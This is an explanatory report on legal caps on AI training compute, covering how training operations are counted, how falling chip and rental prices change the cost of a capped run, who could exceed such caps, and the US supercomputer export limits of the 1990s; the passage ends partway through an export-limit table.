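# Caps on AI training operations when the price of compute keeps falling

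## How a cap on training operations works and what a falling price does to it

A cap on AI training is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, so a government that fears very capable models can limit the operations. The European Union and California already impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a fixed number of operations, and some proposed laws and treaties would ban such training.

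The cap written into law stays the same while each generation of chips performs more operations per dollar. A training run at the cap that only a handful of companies could afford when lawmakers set it may fit a university department's budget ten or fifteen years later. More people can then do a run of that size, and more can also exceed the cap. Governments have to decide whom to watch and whether to lower the cap as prices fall.

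### Counting the operations

Training turns a network of random numbers into a working model. A computer feeds the network data, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, so that the next output is slightly better. All of this is arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole process.

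Speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A cap on training compute applies to the total number of operations, so even a slow cluster can exceed it by running for long enough.

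Engineers have two ways to work out the total. One uses the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts this as two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. A developer could reach 10^25 operations by training a model with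 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, it should include only the parameters in use.

The other way is to use the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reach (their utilisation). In another of the Commission's cases, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The two methods draw on different records, so an inspector can check one against the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, includes that comparison among the possible ways to verify what a developer declares.

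Deciding which operations to count is harder. For the most powerful models, the Commission counts nearly everything that adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests and exploratory experiments that only inform the researchers, and it allows estimates to be off by 30%. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main run, known as pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and outside developers fine-tune the same model over and over. A year later, Erben and colleagues found the phases of training much harder to tell apart. Counting only the main run would also let a developer evade a cap by stopping that run just under the limit and continuing to train the model under another name.

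### Caps and trigger thresholds

The numbers in European and Californian law are trigger thresholds, which are much milder than a cap because training above them stays legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity such as training compute with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. In the European Union, a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model has to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

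Heim and Koessler think such a number should be only a first filter. Training compute predicts a model's error rate, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risks, but each prediction is rough. So they would use the number to pick out models for closer review, and base the developer's obligations on the results of that review.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a cap regime would involve. States would prohibit training runs above a set number of operations, move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research that lets people get around the cap, and check one another's compliance. A cap relies far more than a trigger threshold does on the loose link between the operations used to train a model and the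 danger it poses. A trigger threshold that is too low makes some developers fill in forms for harmless models, whereas a cap that is too low stops those models from being built, and one that is too high leaves a dangerous model legal.

Falling prices also affect a trigger threshold differently from a cap. Under a trigger threshold, the regulator has more files to read. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. If that is too many to review, the regulator can raise the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to single out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under a cap, anyone above the line is breaking the law, so the regulator cannot reduce its caseload by raising the line without making larger runs legal.

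### Why lawmakers count operations and not dollars

Lawmakers could set these limits in money. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. But Heim and Koessler describe practical advantages of counting operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to plan the hardware and budget. The company that rents out the chips can help confirm the total without looking at the model or its data. And using fewer operations to get around a limit is mostly self-defeating, because with the same methods it produces a weaker model.

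Dollars are a less reliable unit for a cap because the amount of computing they buy varies between companies and over time. Google and Amazon design their own chips and get them at close to manufacturing cost, while most others pay Nvidia's margin. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip bought nearly six times the rated performance of a dollar spent on an H100. A dollar cap would therefore let Google train a much larger model than a rival that buys from Nvidia. It would also allow larger training runs as prices fall. If a dollar buys 40% more operations each year, the largest legal run grows by 40% each year, even if no legislature votes to change the cap.

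A cap in operations has the opposite problem, because it fixes the size of the run while the cost of that run falls. Heim and Koessler list the link to cost as one advantage of counting operations, since a high enough threshold affects only rich companies and not start-ups or academics. They also note that this advantage shrinks as compute gets cheaper.

### What the largest legal run costs

The slide is easy to write down. Let F be the cap in operations, P the number of operations a dollar buys today, and h the yearly gain in price-performance, so that h = 1.4 means 40% more operations per dollar each year. After t years the largest run that the cap permits costs

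K(t) = F / (P × h^t)

P is based on a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly an H100, that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak. In one hour it performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. Costs in later years are calculated with h = 1.4.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in a year | Cost today | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 10 years |
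|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | $1.4 million | $260,000 | $48,000 |
| 10^25 | 800 | $14 million | $2.6 million | $480,000 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | $140 million | $26 million | $4.8 million |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | $1.4 billion | $260 million | $48 million |

At that rate, each cost falls tenfold in about 6.8 years (ln 10 / ln 1.4). A developer whose budget just covers 10^25 operations can buy 10^26 with the same budget about seven years later.

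The starting costs are round numbers and could easily be off by a third or more. At the Commission's 50% utilisation, a run of 10^26 costs $111 million. At $2.74 an hour, the going rate in mid-October according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), it costs $190 million. Heim and Koessler estimate only $70 million, but they assume $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their total implies that the chips sustain more than 70% of an H100's peak speed. All of these figures cover only the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

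As for h, Epoch AI estimates that the chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025 gained 49% in performance per dollar each year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Across that interval, a tenfold fall in price would take between 4.5 and 7.5 years. That figure can't be used directly in the formula because Epoch uses purchase prices, and rents can move the other way for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026.

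Epoch and the Commission also count operations differently. Epoch adjusts for numerical precision, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as doing more computation. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches to shorter numbers therefore pays less per operation under the Commission's count, a saving that Epoch's 49% doesn't include, and also uses up a fixed allowance of operations faster.

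### Leaders and followers under a cap

With no cap, everyone benefits when compute gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides this benefit into two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that each actor, including the richest, can train a better model for the same money.

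In their model, hardware price-performance determines how many operations b an investment i buys, b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency then determines how much performance p a model gains from those operations, p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time. If an ability X appears once performance passes a certain level, the big spenders get it first, mid-sized companies some years later, and individuals last. By the time the mid-sized companies have X, the big spenders have moved on to something better, so they keep their lead even though X has spread.

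Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens when performance reaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra compute could barely improve it. At a ceiling, the leaders gain little from cheaper compute, but the access effect continues, so smaller actors close the gap.

A legal cap works much like a ceiling of this kind if it binds, meaning that somebody would otherwise train a larger model. It adds to the model the condition that b can't exceed F. Once an actor can afford F operations, a further fall in the price of chips doesn't increase the size of its largest run, so the part of the performance effect that comes from larger runs disappears. The access effect is unchanged for everyone who can't yet afford F operations.

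Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, a leader has $1 billion to spend on a run, and a follower has $10 million. Without the cap, and with steady budgets, the leader's run stays a hundred times larger than the follower's, however cheap chips become. With the cap, the leader has to stop at 10^26, while the follower can already buy 7.2 × 10^24. The leader's run is therefore about fourteen times larger at the start, and at h = 1.4 the follower catches up in just under eight years.

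In practice, budgets have grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. Cheaper chips account for roughly the remaining factor of 1.5. Most of the growth that a binding cap would stop is therefore growth in spending, so a leader under a cap gives up more than the eight-year example suggests.

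The model of Pilz and colleagues should be read with caution because it is conceptual, and they say its curves aren't meant to represent real slopes. Its basic version also limits actors to AI models they train themselves. But if a leader publishes the parameters of a capped model, followers can use it the same day instead of waiting eight years for chips to get cheaper.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

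The follower who reaches the cap in year eight has caught up with the leader in training operations. Whether the follower's model is as good as the leader's depends on f_a, which the cap doesn't limit.

Cheaper hardware doesn't change the capability of a model trained under the cap. The same 10^26 operations, with the same data and methods, produce the same model whether they cost $140 million or $14 million. Heim and Koessler conclude that gains in price-performance let more people train a model at the threshold but don't change the risk from that model.

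Better algorithms increase what a training run at the cap can achieve. If methods improve by a factor a each year, a run of F operations after t years is equivalent to F × a^t operations with the old methods, a quantity called effective compute. A leader held at the cap keeps improving this way, and so does everyone else who learns the new methods. Large companies can hire the researchers who find these methods and may keep the results secret. If they do, their lead in ability can outlast their lead in scale.

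The price of a capped run falls by a factor of h a year, but the price of matching what a capped run could do in the base year falls by a factor of h × a, because the two kinds of progress multiply. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least two hundredfold. AI hardware at the time was doubling in price-performance about every two years, which explains a factor of four. Most of the remaining factor of fifty or so must have come from better software and better use of the chips.

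The estimates Barnett cites for language models range from 3 to 60 times a year. Even at 3 times a year, with h = 1.4, the cost of a given ability would fall tenfold in about 19 months, while the cost of a fixed number of operations would take almost seven years to fall as far. Barnett sees two separate problems. Models trained legally, below the cap, may become dangerous, and the clusters that can train a dangerous model shrink until they are below the size that anyone monitors. Cheaper chips make clusters of every size available to more people, but they don't cause either problem by themselves.

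### Where the saved money goes

A developer whose capped run used to cost $140 million and now costs $14 million has $126 million left over. A cap on the size of a run doesn't stop the developer from spending that money on AI.

The simplest way to use the savings is to do more runs at the cap. The old budget now pays for ten, so the developer can try ten mixtures of data and keep the best model, or train one model for law and another for chemistry. Under counting rules like the Commission's, the developer couldn't merge the ten into one model and count only one run, because the operations behind all the merged parts count towards the total. But those rules exclude the training of a "parent" model when the developer distils a smaller model from it, which means training the smaller model on the parent's output.

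Developers can also use the additional compute for experiments, which the Commission leaves out of its count so long as they improve the model only through what people learn from them. Researchers find better algorithms through these experiments, so cheaper hardware can still indirectly raise the ability of a model trained under the cap. This is presumably why Barnett's regime restricts some research as well as training. A developer might also stockpile chips for when the limit ends, which would leave an overhang of unused hardware.

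Inference is the running of finished models for users. A model often answers better when it spends more computation on a question, for instance by reasoning at length first. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds that all of them attach obligations to training compute and none to inference. Barnett's proposed ban would also leave inference on existing models unrestricted, on the assumption that those models aren't catastrophically dangerous.

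Researchers disagree about how well longer reasoning can make up for a smaller training run. Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that improvements made after the main run, such as longer reasoning, can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, but they doubt that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. A year later, after the first reasoning models had come out, Erben and colleagues were less sure of that limit and reported that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened. If the later view is right, a developer under a cap has a good reason to put its savings into inference.

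Energy follows the same pattern as money. At the H100's rated power of 700 watts, a run of 10^26 operations uses about 49 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone. A later chip that does ten times as many operations per unit of energy would cut that to about 5 gigawatt-hours. The energy used by one capped run can only fall as chips get more efficient, but total use depends on how many runs, experiments and user requests there are. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Energy efficiency would have to grow just as fast to keep the power draw of each quarter's new chips flat. A cap on the size of a run might slow chip sales, but it would not limit them.

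### How many actors could break the cap

For whoever enforces a cap, the awkward number is the count of actors who could exceed it if they chose to. Call it N. It depends on the cost K, because anyone with more than K to spend on compute can go past F. Fortunes and company sizes often follow a power law, with a few giants and a long tail of smaller players, so a natural guess is that N varies as K^(−α) for some positive α. Under a fixed cap K falls by a factor of h each year, and so

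N grows by a factor of h^α each year

With h = 1.4 and α = 0.5, the number of potential violators grows by 18% a year and is about three times as large once the cost has fallen tenfold. With α = 1, it grows by 40% a year and is ten times as large after the same fall in cost. With α = 2, it nearly doubles every year and ends up a hundred times as large. An inspectorate would face a very different workload in each case, and α is unknown.

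α would also be hard to measure. Forecasts like Kumar and Manning's count models rather than actors, and their totals rise partly because developers are spending more, which would increase N even if prices did not change. If every budget grew by a factor of g a year, N would grow by a factor of (g × h)^α a year. α also need not be the same everywhere on the curve. At $1 billion a run, the candidates are governments and a few very large companies, while at $1 million they include start-ups, universities and well-funded criminals, whose numbers may grow much faster.

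Money isn't the only barrier to a large training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that such runs are a serious engineering challenge and need talented researchers, so fewer people could carry one out than could pay for it. They would also have to get the chips. Barnett notes that a few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes it much easier to track, but expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow unless governments intervene. Even if most of the world's chips stay where inspectors can see them, a cap's effectiveness depends on the absolute number outside those places. At today's speeds, about 8,000 unmonitored H100s could exceed 10^26 operations in a little over a year, and 800 chips ten times as fast could do the same.

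## The cost of training at one fixed scale since 2020

In 2020 no published model had used 10^24 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, took about 3 × 10^23. Google passed 10^24 in 2022 with PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24, and OpenAI passed 10^25 with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Runs of this size have since become ordinary, and some developers have disclosed what theirs cost, so the range from 10^24 to 10^25 is useful for checking whether prices fall at the steady 40% or so a year used in the cost formula. Prices have fallen at that rate on average for companies that buy chips, but rental prices stopped falling in late 2025 and then rose for most of a year.

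### Five training runs

| Model | Release | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 25,000 A100s, by leaked accounts | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | H100s, 30.8 million chip-hours | $62 million at $2 an hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s, 2.8 million chip-hours | $5.6 million at $2 an hour |
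| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Undisclosed | "A few tens of millions" |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Z.ai | 6.8 × 10^24 | Undisclosed | About $9.5 million at $2 an hour |

The compute figures for GPT-4, Llama and Claude come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations. Those for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 are calculated from the active parameters and training tokens their developers published. Meta and DeepSeek also published their chip-hours. The cost of GLM-5 is an estimate that assumes H100s at 40% utilisation, since Z.ai gave no price.

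At $2 per GPU-hour, 10^24 operations cost DeepSeek about $1.7 million and Meta about $1.6 million. DeepSeek-V3's famously low total cost came from the size of its training run, which was about a tenth of Meta's. The Claude figures can't be compared this way because Epoch AI estimated the number of operations, 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, from Anthropic's remark about cost.

These figures all leave out most of the cost of developing a model. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the final run of a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, at around $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also gave a figure of $100 million for GPT-4 but didn't say what it covered. DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes its earlier research.

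For a large developer, the final run at this scale is now a negligible expense. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals also cover experiments and serving customers. At the later rate, Anthropic spends $20 million, roughly the price of 10^25 operations, every four or five hours. A newcomer copying published methods can skip much of the experimentation, so the cost of the final run is a better guide to a newcomer's total cost than to the pioneer's.

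### What a dollar of chips buys

The estimate that chips gain 49% in performance per dollar each year is based on sales and prices for 24 kinds of chip. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the rated speed of all the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid in constant dollars. It fitted an exponential curve to the 12 quarterly figures. The result mostly reflects the chips that sell widely. The prices cover the chip or module without the rest of the server, and the speeds come from specification sheets, so the actual gain on a training run could be quite different.

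The gains were also uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100. The price of an existing chip falls slowly. Epoch puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Buyers have to switch to a newer model to get the rest of the gain. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

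Twelve quarters is a short series, but a longer comparison gives almost the same rate. The GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. That is an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years. An older Epoch estimate was lower, at around 30% a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*). A tenfold fall in price takes almost nine years at 30% a year and under six at 49%.

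### Rents in 2025 and 2026

Many developers rent their chips, and rental prices depend on demand. No single public price series covers the whole period, so the table below combines several. The last column gives the cost of 10^25 operations on H100s running at 40% of their peak, which takes 6.9 million chip-hours.

The first figure is SemiAnalysis data reported by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The next two come from an index by the firm Silicon Data, cited in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). SemiAnalysis itself published the one-year contract prices, which it collects by surveying more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The latest pair comes from Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, as reported in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

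| Date | H100 rent per hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $6.62 | $46 million | SemiAnalysis, short contracts |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | $21 million | Silicon Data |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | $16 million | Silicon Data |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $12 million | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $16 million | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | $19 million | Ornn |
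| September 2026 | $3.28 | $23 million | Ornn |

Prices can be compared safely only within one series, because short rentals usually cost more than long ones. Silicon Data's index fell 23% in nine months, SemiAnalysis' rose 38% in five, and Ornn's rose 22% in one. A regulator in September 2024 who expected the cost of 10^25 operations to fall from $21 million at 40% a year would have predicted about $11 million for September 2026, but the actual cost was about $23 million.

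CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the $6.62 rental price from late 2023, unless the two figures describe different kinds of contract. SemiAnalysis also found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before.

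At Ornn's September prices, switching from an H100 to a B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, would have saved a renter only roughly 10%. The B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice the H100's price, and its rated speed at the same precision is about 2.3 times as high. When chips are scarce, their owners can keep most of the gain from better hardware. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median posted price for the newest group of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of that rise came from expensive models joining the newest group, so it overstates the increase for any one chip.

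The cause was a shortage of manufacturing capacity, which CNAS traces to logic wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut processors) and memory. The chipmaker TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. The fast memory that AI chips need also uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

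Small customers were affected most. Large AI companies sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half the providers it asked had sold out. The access effect had reversed for start-ups and universities hoping to train at 10^24 operations.

By November 2026 rental prices had begun to fall again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, reports that SpaceX, which rents out computing from its data centres, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. A few weeks of cuts don't establish a trend, but they suggest that over a decade the price of a capped run might hold steady for long periods, then drop sharply as new factories open or demand slackens. Factories keep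 adding to the world's stock of chips even while prices hold steady. A regulator who takes a year of high rents as proof that the cap is safe could be surprised by the next surplus.

### Who has trained at this scale

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations. Sorting them by release date gives this count of developers:

| By | Developers with a model at 10^25 FLOP or more | Countries |
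|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 3 | United States |
| End of 2024 | 11 | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
| Mid-2025 | 12 | The same four |

The three developers in 2023 were OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection. Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Mistral, Aramco, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined in 2024, and Huawei in 2025. The count is a minimum. Epoch looked for announced models that scored well, and it found another 22 that might also be above the threshold. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated the compute from test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models of known size.

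More developers have reached 10^24 operations. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. By the end of 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and 01.AI, all Chinese, had also trained models using between 10^24 and 10^25. With the 11 in the table, that makes at least 15 developers in five countries. Nobody has a comparable count for the lower threshold, because databases of notable models cover a size less thoroughly once the leading developers have moved past it.

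Cheaper hardware explains little of this spread. Eight of the 12 developers reached this scale in 2024, and the chips companies bought that year were only 23% better per dollar than those of 2023. The developers of some models released in 2024 would have had to secure their chips during the flat stretch, when the yearly gain was 6%. Chip rents fell as the 2023 shortage eased, which must have helped companies without their own data centres. But Meta, Google, Nvidia and ByteDance could have paid for 10^25 operations at the 2023 price. They went ahead because ChatGPT had made such a model look worth buying and because they could now get enough chips.

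The split is similar for the largest runs. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for only about a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports. Anthropic's spending on compute rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, while chips improved perhaps 3.5-fold.

The difference between rising budgets and falling prices matters for a cap because only some groups can raise their budgets much. A company can raise its budget a hundredfold in three years if investors are keen, but a university can't, and neither can most criminals. So far, training at 10^25 operations has spread mostly among firms that got richer or more willing to spend. Everyone else depends on the price falling, and it has fallen much more slowly than those firms' budgets have grown.

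### The 2024 forecast

In March 2024 CNAS projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s companies would train models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It expected rising costs to leave only a few companies training the most advanced models, while older abilities spread quickly. It also projected that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

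The thousandfold figure, which works out to a factor of four a year, depends more on algorithms than on chips. CNAS assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which supplies a factor of about 2.7, and hardware supplies the remaining factor of 1.5. A run with a fixed number of operations benefits only from the hardware gain, so its cost would fall seven- or eightfold in five years. Most of the predicted fall therefore comes from using smaller runs, which a cap on operations doesn't restrict.

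For hardware that companies buy, the forecast of 1.5 times a year almost exactly matches what Epoch later measured. Rental prices in 2026 did not fall at anything near that rate. DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough test of the forecast for the cost of a given ability, because it beat the original GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks 21 months later. CNAS's rate makes a run about 11 times cheaper over that period, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million implies a cost of about $62 million for GPT-4's final run, which fits CNAS's "tens of millions". This test covers only one pair of models, and DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good at saving compute.

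Leading developers increased training compute faster than CNAS expected. CNAS projected that the compute of the largest runs would double every seven months, which would have meant a tenfold increase in the 23 months after GPT-4's release. In February 2025, at the end of that period, xAI released Grok-3, which according to Epoch AI was the first model above 10^26 operations. It used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer will reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute around the middle of 2027. CNAS also thought private companies could pay for this without government money. That looks right, since according to its 2026 report, five American firms are planning almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year.

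CNAS overestimated how far developers with restricted access to hardware would fall behind. It expected them to trail the leaders by two to three years as long as algorithmic improvements remained widely available. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with freely downloadable parameters, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on tests of hacking ability. Those tests cover one skill, and Chinese developers have had more access to American chips than the forecast assumed, so the result doesn't prove that hardware limits are useless. But a lag of six to seven months gives regulators much less time to prepare than the two to three years CNAS expected.

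### Can a $1,000 budget catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will nearly match the leaders even with no cap in place. Their reason is that extra compute helps less and less as a model improves. They measure this with loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, so that lower is better. With C operations a well-designed model reaches

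L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute removes. Everything else shrinks by about 30% for each tenfold increase in C.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10^20 operations. Cheaper chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers get these gains. The small one keeps spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9 times a year. The leader also multiplies its budget by 3.57 a year, and its effective compute grows 14 times. After t years, the difference in their losses is

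gap(t) = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, and then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run. By year twenty it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, so the far end of the curve is hypothetical. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because the gap would close sooner if the leader ran out of money.

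Gundlach and colleagues offer a way to judge how small a gap of 0.09 is. They ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. An ideal observer could therefore still tell the models apart after ten years from a sentence or two, though a human reader would need far more text.

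The result depends far more on shared algorithms than on cheaper chips. With no hardware gain, which is roughly what renters got between 2024 and 2026, the gap peaks after 4.1 years instead of 3.3 and is 0.15 after ten years. If the leaders kept every new method secret and the small developer gained only from cheaper chips, the gap would peak at 0.55 after about six years and would still be 0.49 after ten. CNAS noted in 2024 that some leading labs were already withholding information about their best models.

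The timing of the peak also depends on how quickly returns diminish. An earlier estimate of how loss falls with compute has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, which moves the peak out to about ten years. Loss may also be the wrong measure. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a tiny improvement in average prediction can hide a large gain in ability, for instance when a model learns the rules of arithmetic, which affect few tokens. In a contest such as a cyberattack, a slight edge might win every time. The leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks with many steps that must all go right. Finally, the formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

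The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens closed quickly. But a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When the same researchers sorted models by number of parameters, a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models.

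At today's price of $1.4 million for 10^24 operations, and with operations per dollar growing 40% a year, $1,000 would not pay for a run of that size until the late 2040s. So if the small developer does nearly match the leader, it will do so with far fewer operations, well under any cap now in law or proposed. This is why Gundlach and colleagues doubt that limits on total compute can keep advanced abilities from spreading. They call the years when large developers are far ahead a "governance window", in which a regulator has only a few companies to deal with and those companies can work out safety procedures before everyone has similar models.

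## United States export limits on supercomputers, 1990s to 2006

Export law provides the longest record of a legal limit on computing during a period of falling prices. From 1991 to 2006, the United States restricted foreign sales of computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government wanted to keep rival countries from doing the calculations behind nuclear weapons, codebreaking and advanced conventional arms. Chips improved so quickly that it raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, from 195 MTOPS to 190,000.

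An MTOPS rating measures speed, as FLOP/s does. The formula adjusted the rate of each processor in a machine for the length of the numbers it handled, then combined the results. Even 190,000 MTOPS is about 2 × 10^11 operations per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed of an A100.

### Seven increases in eight years

According to *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense Departments, the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries until the mid-1980s. Personal computers made that impossible because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them, and in 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them. For the fastest machines, the United States coordinated with Japan, the other main supplier. In 1991 the two countries agreed to treat any computer of 195 MTOPS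 or more as a supercomputer, which meant that most sales required special safeguards.

A 1994 Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers*, raised the threshold to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

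From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, while exporters could expect to be refused one for Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the speed above which a sale to Tier 3 countries needed a licence. The first two rows show the older supercomputer threshold.

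| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New agreement with Japan |
| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Rapid technical advances, weighed against the spread of weapons |
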